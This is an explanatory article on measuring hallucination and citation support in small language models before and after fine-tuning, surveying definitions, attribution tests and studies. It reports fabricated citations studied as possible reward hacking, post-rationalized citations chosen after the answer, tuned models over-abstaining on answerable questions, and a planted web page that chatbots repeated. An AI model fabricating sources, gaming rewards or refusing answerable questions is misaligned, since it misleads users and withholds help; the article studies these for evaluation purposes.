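# Measuring hallucination and citation support before and after fine-tuning a small language model

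## What hallucination and citation support mean

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models make factual mistakes in fluent prose. They give wrong dates, cite papers that don't exist, and attribute claims to real sources that don't contain them. Researchers call these failures hallucination, a loose term that covers several different things. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples chosen for some purpose, can make these failures rarer or more frequent, and you can't tell which from how fluent the tuned model is. Finding out requires asking the starting model (the model before fine-tuning) and the tuned model the same questions, then comparing their errors. That comparison depends on first defining what counts as an error.

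### Fine-tuning, and what counts as small

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) divides training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text, and post-training, which shapes how the model responds to requests. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training.

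Its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pairs prompts with example answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. If x is a prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the example answer, training adjusts the weights to minimise

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each token of the example a high probability. Truth doesn't appear anywhere in that formula. A false sentence among the examples pulls on the weights just as a true one does, and so does a citation, whether or not the cited work exists.

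Updating billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so many people train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. The recipe in *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) is typical. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only a correction ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices. Their shared dimension r, the rank, was 4, 8 or 16 in that study. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 8, A and B together hold 65,536. The study never merged its adapters into W, so removing an adapter restores the starting model for before-and-after testing. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. Türkoğlu reports that researchers used it to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes of memory.

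Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. People can easily prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, so matching their preferences doesn't make a model truthful.

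There is no agreed size limit for a "small" language model. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) gives a typical range of 1 to 12 billion parameters, while *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets the limit near 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) offers a more practical definition, that a small model fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. A range of roughly 1 to 10 billion is a convention, but a sensible one, because it covers the models that a person or a small team can fine-tune in a few hours on graphics processors.

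### False, or only unsupported

Suppose a model's prompt contains a text saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher on summarization might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

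Each researcher would be following the custom of a field. According to Liu and colleagues, the word "hallucination" came from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for content that the original document doesn't support. As models became more capable and people relied on them for knowledge of the world, the word came to include factual errors. A hallucination can therefore mean either a claim (a single checkable statement of fact) that is false or a claim unsupported by the source it is supposed to rest on.

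A claim can be false or unsupported without being both. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a document that says the most recent Summer Olympics, in 2024, took place on Mars. If a user asks where the 2024 Games were according to the document, "Paris" is true but unsupported, while "on Mars" would be supported but false.

How often unsupported statements are also false depends on the model. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and the rest by four systems. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article didn't support, and over 90% of the material added from outside the article was also wrong. For those systems, then, an unsupported statement was usually false, but there were exceptions. One article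 about a London mayoral race never mentions the year of the election, yet a fine-tuned model and the human journalist both correctly supplied "2016". Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and are willing to accept it where it improves the summary. Someone building a tool for lawyers probably wouldn't accept it. Pretrained systems also had the highest share of true additions, which suggests that lack of support becomes a less reliable sign of falsehood as models learn more about the world.

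Definitions vary further than this. Bang and colleagues count an output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the model's training data or its prompt. By that definition, a model trained on text up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games is not hallucinating, although its claim is out of date and false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. This means two published rates may differ partly because they use different definitions. The definition also affects how to read a well-known result, in which InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, hallucinated at a rate of 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. According to Türkoğlu, those rates count only information absent from the supplied text. Some of the information counted as hallucinated may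 therefore have been true.

The two senses correspond to two ways of using a model. In closed-book answering, the model works from what it learned in training, with no documents supplied. In grounded answering, it works from documents in the prompt, often ones that a search step has just retrieved. A model can be good at one and bad at the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the same models on both tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1 on closed-book questions and 36.2 on long answers from a supplied document, while GPT-5 mini scored 16.0 and 58.3. The scores depend on how hard each test is, but difficulty alone can't explain why the two models rank in opposite order on the two tests.

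An earlier experiment shows the same separation between correctness and citation support within a single model. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave ChatGPT ambiguous factual questions. With five retrieved passages in the prompt, its answers contained 40.4% of the expected short answers, and the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its statements. They then had it answer without the passages and attached the best-matching passage to each statement afterwards. Correctness fell only slightly, to 38.3%, while support fell to 26.7%.

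A model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it doesn't know. A hallucination rate can be very misleading without the abstention rate. Bang and colleagues tested thirteen models on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia pages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined 83% of them and got 48% of the rest wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 14% and got 85% of the rest wrong. Out of every hundred questions, Llama answered about 9 correctly and 8 incorrectly, while Qwen answered about 13 correctly and 73 incorrectly. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Abstention is the only good response to some questions, such as the same benchmark's request for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist.

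In grounded answering, a model should abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used identical wording to tell Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three models that other teams had trained from it to do this. The models still varied widely, abstaining on 15% to 52% of questions.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) provides a definition of "supported". Let s be a statement read at a certain time, and let P be whatever the system gives as its source, such as a paragraph of Wikipedia. Then s is attributable to P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s".

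Their running example is a conversation about George Harrison. A user asks for Harrison's first solo album, and the system names "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25.

Nobody can apply the test to that reply as it stands, because "according to this paragraph, he was 25 years old" leaves open who "he" is. Putting in the name doesn't fix it either: Harrison was 25 for one year of his life, and the sentence doesn't pin down which moment it is about. The statement has to carry its context with it: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Rashkin and colleagues call a sentence that can be understood on its own, given only the time of reading, a standalone proposition. (Rewriting thousands of model answers this way is a job in itself, and a source of errors.)

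The test can now be applied to the example. The Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month the album came out, but not his age. A reader has to subtract, and to notice that his birthday had already passed by November. Rashkin and colleagues still count the claim as attributable, so a source can support claims that a reader works out from it as well as claims it states directly.

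How far it extends is less clear. In another of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must already know that those three films make up the trilogy and must assume that the claim is about the theatrical versions. The generic hearer is an idealisation, and real readers differ in what they know and how strict they are. In their own study, the researchers had five people judge each example and used the majority verdict to compare systems. They failed the whole response if any piece of its information was missing from the source.

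Rashkin and colleagues deliberately treat the source as given and do not judge whether a statement is factual. They think that judgment also requires a separate measure of the source's quality. If the paragraph had given the album's date as November 1967 by mistake, it would have supported the claim that Harrison was 24.

Software usually approximates the test by checking for entailment. One text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, if someone who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. "Harrison released his debut solo album in November 1968" entails "Harrison released an album in the 1960s", but the reverse doesn't hold because the second sentence doesn't specify the month. An entailment model is a classifier that decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis. Gao and colleagues use one that takes the cited passages as the premise and the model's statement as the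 hypothesis, and returns 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. They interpret a 1 to mean that the statement is true based on those passages alone, and they explicitly link this interpretation to the "according to" definition. The match is imperfect because a human hearer uses background knowledge, while a classifier relies on what it learned in training. Some evaluators prompt a general language model to decide instead. Both kinds of automatic checker are called judges, and both make mistakes.

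### Five questions about a citation

Support is one of several things that can go wrong with a citation. For the claim about Harrison's age, an evaluator could ask:

1. Does the source exist? The model may cite a biography that nobody wrote, which is a fabricated citation.
2. Is it on the topic? A history of the Liverpool docks may be real and have nothing on the album.
3. Does it support the claim? A page with the album's date but no date of birth is on the topic and still doesn't give his age.
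4. Is the source right? A page with a misprinted date supports a wrong age.
5. Did the model use it? The age may have come from training, with the citation picked afterwards to match.

Language models without a search component, including early versions of ChatGPT, often fabricated references. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, consider these relatively easy to spot. It is harder to spot a citation that points to a real, relevant page that doesn't support the claim, and such citations are common. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations in web research reports by 14 models. For the commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the share of citations that supported the specific claim ranged from 39% to 77%. For GPT-5.4, all links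 worked and 94% of the cited pages were relevant, but 48% of citations supported the claim.

That study calls its support measure "Fact Check", but the measure compares the claim with the cited page and doesn't establish whether the claim is true. A working link is only a rough sign that a source exists, since a real article behind a paywall fails the link check. The support verdicts came from a language model that the researchers calibrated against 50 to 100 manual reviews, so the exact percentages are imprecise. The gap between relevance and support is probably too large for that imprecision to explain.

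None of these checks test whether the source is right. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain recounts how easily he got a false claim repeated. He published a page on his own website that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself first, based on a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. An answer that repeated the ranking and cited his page would pass the checks for existence, topic and support.

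Whether the model used the source is the hardest of the five to settle, because the answer may look the same either way. Wallat and colleagues imagine a model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that agreed, which they call post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the document was among those supplied, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

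Khan and Bhuyan tested for this in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words of an answer onto the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the question again. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After four words of that answer were added to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Citations moved to the altered passage 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the time on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% of the time on a fourth set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had reported up to 57% for a much larger model, but they counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the results aren't comparable. The test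 shows that a citation followed the wording and not the content if it moves to the planted words, but a citation that doesn't move may still have been chosen after the fact.

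## What fine-tuning does to hallucination and citing

Fine-tuning can change several behaviors at once. The tuned model may get facts wrong that the starting model got right. It may start stating details it has no basis for, or cite more often and so invent more citations. It may also decline more or fewer questions, and rely more or less on the documents in its prompt. Some of these behaviors can improve while others get worse, so an evaluation that measures only one can easily miss the rest. Researchers have studied the loss of known facts most carefully, and there is much less evidence on abstention and the use of supplied documents.

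### New facts and old ones

Example answers often contain facts that the model never picked up in pre-training. Training then pushes it to state things it has no basis for, and researchers suspected that it might learn to do so in general. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with closed-book questions on a single model, Google's PaLM 2-M. They needed to know which facts the model already had, and devised a sorting method called SLiCK. It puts each question to the model many times, with a different handful of solved examples in the prompt each time. The model answers both greedily, taking the most probable token at every step, and by sampling with some randomness. Each fact then falls into one of four groups:

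- HighlyKnown: the greedy answer is right every time.
- MaybeKnown: the greedy answer is right some of the time.
- WeaklyKnown: the greedy answer is never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is.
- Unknown: no answer is ever right.

"Known" here means only that the model answers correctly and consistently. Whether a fact is known depends on the model, so anyone who switches starting models has to sort the facts again.

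PaLM learned the Unknown examples more slowly than the others, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. After training on Unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learned the examples. Replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" largely prevented this decline.

Stopping training early may not be enough to protect a model's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) went through the training data only once, yet LLaMA-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 examples of facts it had never completed correctly than after training on 240. The choice of facts also mattered. With 1,920 examples, the model correctly answered 83.5% of its best-known test questions after training on unknown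 facts, compared with 93.2% after training on well-known ones. Both comparisons are between tuned models, so neither measures the loss relative to the starting model.

### The experiment on a small model

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues rebuilt the 2024 experiment with small open models, mainly Qwen 2.5-1.5B, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about Wikipedia facts, such as the capital of France. They trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and held out other HighlyKnown facts for testing. Learning one country's capital teaches a model almost nothing about another's, so accuracy on each group measures something different. Accuracy on the known training facts measures whether the model has learned the task format, accuracy on the unknown facts measures whether it is learning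 new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts measures whether it is losing old ones. Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a loss of this last kind, where the model wrongly answers a question that it got right before fine-tuning.

In the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), the model learned the format, and its accuracy on held-out facts reached 93%. As it then began to learn the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell, levelling off at 78% once it had learned them. When the researchers left the unknown facts out, accuracy did not fall in this way and finished at 95.8%. Leaving them out also halved the training set, so this control doesn't fully separate the effect of new facts from the effect of more training, but a later experiment with made-up places does.

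They tried several ways of limiting the damage:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | about 95% | 81.4% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA did nearly as much harm as full fine-tuning. The LoRA results matter most to people who tune small models, who might otherwise assume that a small adapter can't do much harm to the base model.

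Attention-only training works by preventing the model from learning the new facts at all. A language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. When only the attention layers were trained, the model still answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly. That suits someone who wants a new format or tone and no new facts. It is less clear that the method works in larger models. In an appendix on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the whole attention block didn't prevent forgetting, but the results they cite, apparently from the smaller model, show that it did.

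Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while holding the rest of its behaviour roughly in place. The researchers first trained for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy of the result, the teacher. They then trained on everything, minimising

L = L_task + λ · KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student).

L_task is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the student's token probabilities have drifted from the teacher's, and λ, set to 1, controls how heavily the loss penalizes that drift. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points below for standard training.

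Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but milder. Standard training left held-out accuracy at 85–86%, compared with 95–97% when the training data contained no unknown facts. All of these figures are for facts the starting model knew very well. Accuracy on half-known facts fell more, from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a test made up only of questions the starting model always gets right will understate the loss. Even training on known facts alone reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the model barely knew, from roughly 16% to below 5%.

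### Why the old facts go

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the answer, because every training example has one. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts push out old ones as the model runs short of room. The third is interference, in which a new fact disturbs the stored facts that most resemble it.

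To tell these explanations apart, researchers invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some names were splices of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If behaviour cloning caused the harm, both kinds should be equally harmful, since each is an unknown fact that the model learns to state outright. If the cause were simply a shortage of capacity, the harm should grow with the number of facts, whatever the names look like. The model learned both kinds completely, but at a million facts, training on the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the codes lowered it by between 0 and 4.

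The loss shrank as code replaced more of the spliced name. The researchers swapped one or two pieces of a spliced name for pieces of code and trained on 10,000 facts for each kind of name. The loss was 10.3 points for full splices, 7.2 with one piece swapped, 3.8 with two, and 2.1 for codes. Losses were larger for the kinds of name whose internal representations in the untrained model more closely resembled those of real cities.

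A simple model of memory explains why resemblance should matter. Suppose each subject x has a vector k_x, each answer y has a vector u_y, and the network scores an answer by u_yᵀ W k_x, where W stands for everything it has stored. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, adds η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ to W. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The score of answer y for an old subject h therefore changes by

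η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩.

The last factor is the overlap between the new subject and the old one. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece nudges the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. Learning the same thing about a random code changes the model just as much but barely affects Milan, because their vectors have little overlap. The derivation relies on several idealisations, and it predicts which facts will be hurt more, but not by how many points.

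This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, although the made-up facts all had the same form, a place and its country. It is weaker evidence against behaviour cloning as a cause of other hallucinations, because the held-out questions included only ones the model could already answer. A model could keep every fact it had and still learn to guess at questions it used to decline. Detecting this requires test questions the starting model can't answer.

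### An ordinary set of instructions

Few people fine-tune on bare lists of facts. Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. They turned some of those facts into questions and tested the model on 229 that SLiCK had marked as HighlyKnown.

Accuracy started at 82.1%, peaked at 86.9% after three epochs and ended at 79.5% after five. The researchers emphasise the 7.4-point loss from the peak. The loss from the starting model is 2.6 points, or a net six questions out of 229, which could easily be chance. Someone deciding whether to replace the starting model with the tuned one needs the smaller figure. The peak helps in deciding when to stop training, but it probably overstates the model's accuracy a little because it is the highest of many noisy measurements.

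Self-distillation raised accuracy by 3.1 points and attention-only training raised it by 4.3, so instruction tuning can also make a small model better at recalling facts it has already learned. The evidence that fine-tuning causes forgetting is strong when the training data contains many new facts, but fairly weak for this more typical run.

The run also shows that a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) can score well on helpfulness after becoming less accurate. The researchers measured general helpfulness by having a larger model compare answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. With standard training, the fourth epoch scored best, and the share of answers rated better than the reference had risen from 38.8% to 50.5%. But factual accuracy fell from 86.9% to 80.3% between the third and fourth epochs.

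### Learning to invent figures

A model can also learn to add false details about a text in its prompt. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, used QLoRA to tune Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They trained a second version further, on 500 finance questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. The starting model and both tuned versions then summarised the same 240 passages, 160 of them synthetic and 80 from companies' annual reports. Li and Liu used a pattern matcher to check each summary for sums of money that weren't in the passage.

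It flagged 5.4% of the starting model's summaries, 82.5% of those from the model tuned on financial style, and 90.8% of those from the version with added numeracy training. (The abstract gives the last figure as 98%, but the tables give 90.8% throughout.) To check whether the extra volume of training explained the difference, Li and Liu tuned another model on 3,500 style examples. Its rate was 64.6%, but it often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, which left less room for invented content.

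The pattern matcher wrongly flagged the starting model for sums it had copied correctly from annual reports. The cleanest comparison is therefore on the 120 passages that contained no sums of money or other absolute quantities, where any currency figure must be invented. On these passages, the rate of invented figures was 0.8% for the starting model, 96.7% after style training and 90.0% with numeracy training added. Fine-tuning clearly did harm. Li and Liu also conclude that numeracy training makes the problem worse, but this is less certain because the numeracy-trained model did slightly better on these passages.

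Many of the invented figures were stock phrases that appeared whatever the passage was about. "Operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the style-tuned model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" in half of the numeracy-trained model's. Li and Liu call this template injection. SFT trains the model to reproduce what its examples have in common, which here apparently included a cash-flow figure, so this can happen without the model forgetting anything. A more varied set of examples might do far less harm, so these rates shouldn't be used to predict results in other projects.

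An overall quality score would have mostly hidden the decline in summaries. On a five-point scale, with ten samples per task, style training lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6 but raised it for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 and for extracting risk factors from 3.6 to 4.4. The average of the three fell only from about 4.0 to 3.6.

### More citations, and more fabricated ones

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tracked fabricated citations through the stages of post-training. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, fixing the predictions and the analysis before querying any model. The study covered three model series. Two were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, post-trained with a public recipe called Tülu 3, and the third was OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The twelve checkpoints were each series' base model (pre-trained only), its versions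 after SFT and after DPO, and its final release.

The 900 questions came from US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real works that few others cite, and a third had no correct citation. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. The first contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request for a longer answer that didn't mention sources. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was fabricated, so an answer with no citations counted as not fabricating.

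On the obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the rise happened at SFT. Across all questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after SFT as in the base models and 17 times as high after DPO, with no further change at the last stage.

Fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones. Naboulsi had predicted the steepest rise for obscure works, where a correct citation exists but the model is unlikely to reproduce it and should therefore be most likely to fabricate one. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known works. A test set of only obscure works would therefore miss a good part of the problem.

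Asking post-trained models for citations raised their fabrication rate from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to about 45%, so length explains less than half of the increase. In base models, asking for citations lowered the rate from 9.0% to 0.8%.

Base models rarely cite, so a low rate of fabricated citations doesn't show that their citations are reliable. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, against 76.3% for the final release, so it couldn't have fabricated citations in many more than 5% of them. When asked for sources, the base models mostly stopped citing altogether, but the Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of the added checkpoints, went from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as the post-trained models did. Across all fifteen checkpoints, asking for citations barely changed the base models' citation rate but still raised that of the post-trained models.

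A report of the fabrication rate should therefore also give the share of answers that cite anything and the share of citations that are fabricated. The starting model matters too, because people who fine-tune a small model usually begin with one that has already been through post-training and will tend to fabricate often from the outset. This makes the jump from 4.8% to 56.7% a poor guide to what further tuning will do, and training aimed at better citations may well lower the rate.

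The absolute rates depend on an automatic checker that makes mistakes, and 73.7% becomes 57.2% under the analysis Naboulsi originally registered. The contrast between prompts appears in both analyses. Naboulsi considers whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking (scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse at the goal itself) and answers "possibly, but not proven". A model that has simply learned to follow instructions, and cannot look anything up, would also make up sources when asked for them.

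### Abstention and supplied passages

The evidence on abstention is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also traced a Llama 3.1 model through the Tülu stages and measured how often it declined questions it should have declined. On most kinds of question, abstention tended to improve through SFT and DPO, then got worse after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Together with Naboulsi's results, this means the same training recipe can improve abstention on one test and multiply fabricated citations on another.

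More abstention isn't always an improvement. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that included "Unknown" as an option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy but also made models choose "Unknown" more often when a correct answer was available, which they did on 34.5% of such questions.

The drawback is clearest in models tuned specifically to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for answering from retrieved documents, compared such models with the Qwen2.5 models they came from. A method called Trust-Align raised correct abstention in a 3-billion-parameter model from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the tuned model attempted only 43.6% of the questions it could have answered, and its answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The training made the models more reluctant to answer but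 no better at telling which questions to decline.

None of this settles what happens to abstention when someone fine-tunes a small model for an unrelated purpose, which is the usual case. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes earlier evidence that fine-tuning can weaken abstention, and says that how abstention changes during realistic supervised fine-tuning is underexplored.

The evidence on supplied passages is also thin. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) and *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) both rely on a 2024 result by Goyal and colleagues that when a model can answer many training examples from memory, those examples come to dominate the updates and the model uses its prompt less. To counter this, one project trained on examples that required strict adherence to supplied claims, and the other trained on passages that contradicted what the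 model had already learned.

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) provide the best before-and-after figures for small models. They used LoRA to tune Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. They tested each model with eight sentences of background that pointed to the right answer, with eight that pointed to a wrong one, and with none. Tuning on questions alone made the smallest models worse at using helpful background. With that background, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 49.7% at 0.6 billion parameters and from 73.9% to 68.3% at 1.7 billion. It changed by at most about 2 points in the larger models.

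Tuning with relevant background in the prompt had the opposite effect. The smallest model's accuracy rose to 73.8% with helpful sentences but fell from 15.3% to 8.9% with misleading ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat that fall as a loss of robustness. But in a grounded system, the model is supposed to follow the supplied text even when the text is wrong, so the same change can count as both better support and worse factual accuracy.

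These scores measure whether a model picks the right option, not whether the passages support each statement in a written answer. Of these studies, only Li and Liu's, which uses summaries, comes close to measuring that support in a small model before and after tuning, and it covers just numbers and a few stock claims about trends.

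## Building the test set and fixing the conditions

A before-and-after comparison measures the effect of training only if nothing else changed. It is easy to change the prompt by accident, because the natural choice is to test the tuned model with the prompt it trained on and the starting model with an ordinary one. *DeclineCraft* reports that Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model tuned to abstain when it cannot answer, correctly abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions, against 35.7% for the model it came from. But Abstain-R1 had its own prompt template, and the untuned model reached 75.7% with that same template. About 40 of the 52 points therefore came from the prompt, and the other 12 from the training.

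### Choosing the comparison models

The basic comparison gives the starting model and the tuned model the same prompt. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) did this for eight models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters, tuned to extract merchants' details from financial transactions. It tried two prompts and kept the decoding settings, scoring program and 1,213 test records the same. All 16 combinations of model and prompt improved after tuning, by 0.21 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. Six of the untuned models did better with one prompt and two with the other, so using a single prompt can make a starting model look worse than it is. It is safer to test both models with both the training prompt and a prompt that suits the starting model, chosen using questions outside the test.

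The test should also include the starting model with a few good examples in its prompt. Examples show a model what kind of answer to give without changing its weights, so if they produce the same gain as fine-tuning, the gain didn't require fine-tuning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 points, closing much of the gap to its instruction-tuned version. They didn't reproduce the effect of instruction tuning on format, since the base model still set out its reasoning in numbered steps at most 22% of the time.

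Worked examples in the prompt can also hide the effects of fine-tuning. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts it knew and another on facts it didn't. On new questions from EntityQuestions, the copy tuned on unknown facts scored 12 points lower, but adding examples shrank the gap to about 2 points. They reported whichever set of examples most helped the weaker copy, which favours a small gap. When they repeated the experiment with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the examples widened the gap from 2.6 to 12.8 points. Any score with examples should therefore appear alongside the score without them.

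The remaining control is a model tuned only on facts that the starting model already knew. It learns the same answer format as the main tuned model, so a difference between the two is probably due to the new facts. It should train for the same number of steps as the main model and on the same number of examples, with extra known facts replacing the new ones, unlike the half-sized control that Kaplan and colleagues used.

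Such a control also helps with another problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes how one model may outscore another only because it has seen more of that kind of task. One remedy, called train-before-test, is to give every model some training on the task before comparing them. For reasoning tasks, however, different training sets can give the same base model very different scores, so the control's examples should match the real ones in everything except the facts they contain.

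### Groups of questions

Five groups of questions keep the different effects of training apart:

| Questions | What a change reveals |
|---|---|
| Known before tuning, absent from the training data | Loss of old facts |
| Taught in the training data | Learning of new facts |
| Outside the training domain | How far gains and losses spread |
| No answer exists, or the model can't know it | Guessing and invented sources |
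| Supplied documents lack the answer | Filling gaps instead of abstaining |

The known facts have to be ones the starting model knew. To sort them with SLiCK, Kaplan and colleagues ran each question 20 times and kept only the types of fact for which at least 30% of questions were HighlyKnown. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, used a single run and counted a question as known if the model got it right. This takes much less compute, but the model starts with a perfect score on the known group, lucky guesses included, so its score can only fall. A fresh run of the starting model gives a fairer "before" score. Both models should then answer the same questions, because sorting them again for the tuned model would remove the facts it had lost.

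Each taught fact needs to be tested with several forms of question. *From Style to Facts* (2025) taught new facts to two Gemini 1.5 models and found that accuracy was generally highest when the test took the same form as the training examples. A test that only repeats the training format will therefore overstate how well the model can use what it learned.

How close the test questions are to the training domain also matters. When Gong and colleagues tested their two EntityQuestions-tuned copies of Llama on other material, the 12-point gap between them fell to 9 and 4 points on two fairly similar question sets, and to 1 point on MMLU. Testing only on a general exam like MMLU would have missed almost all of the difference.

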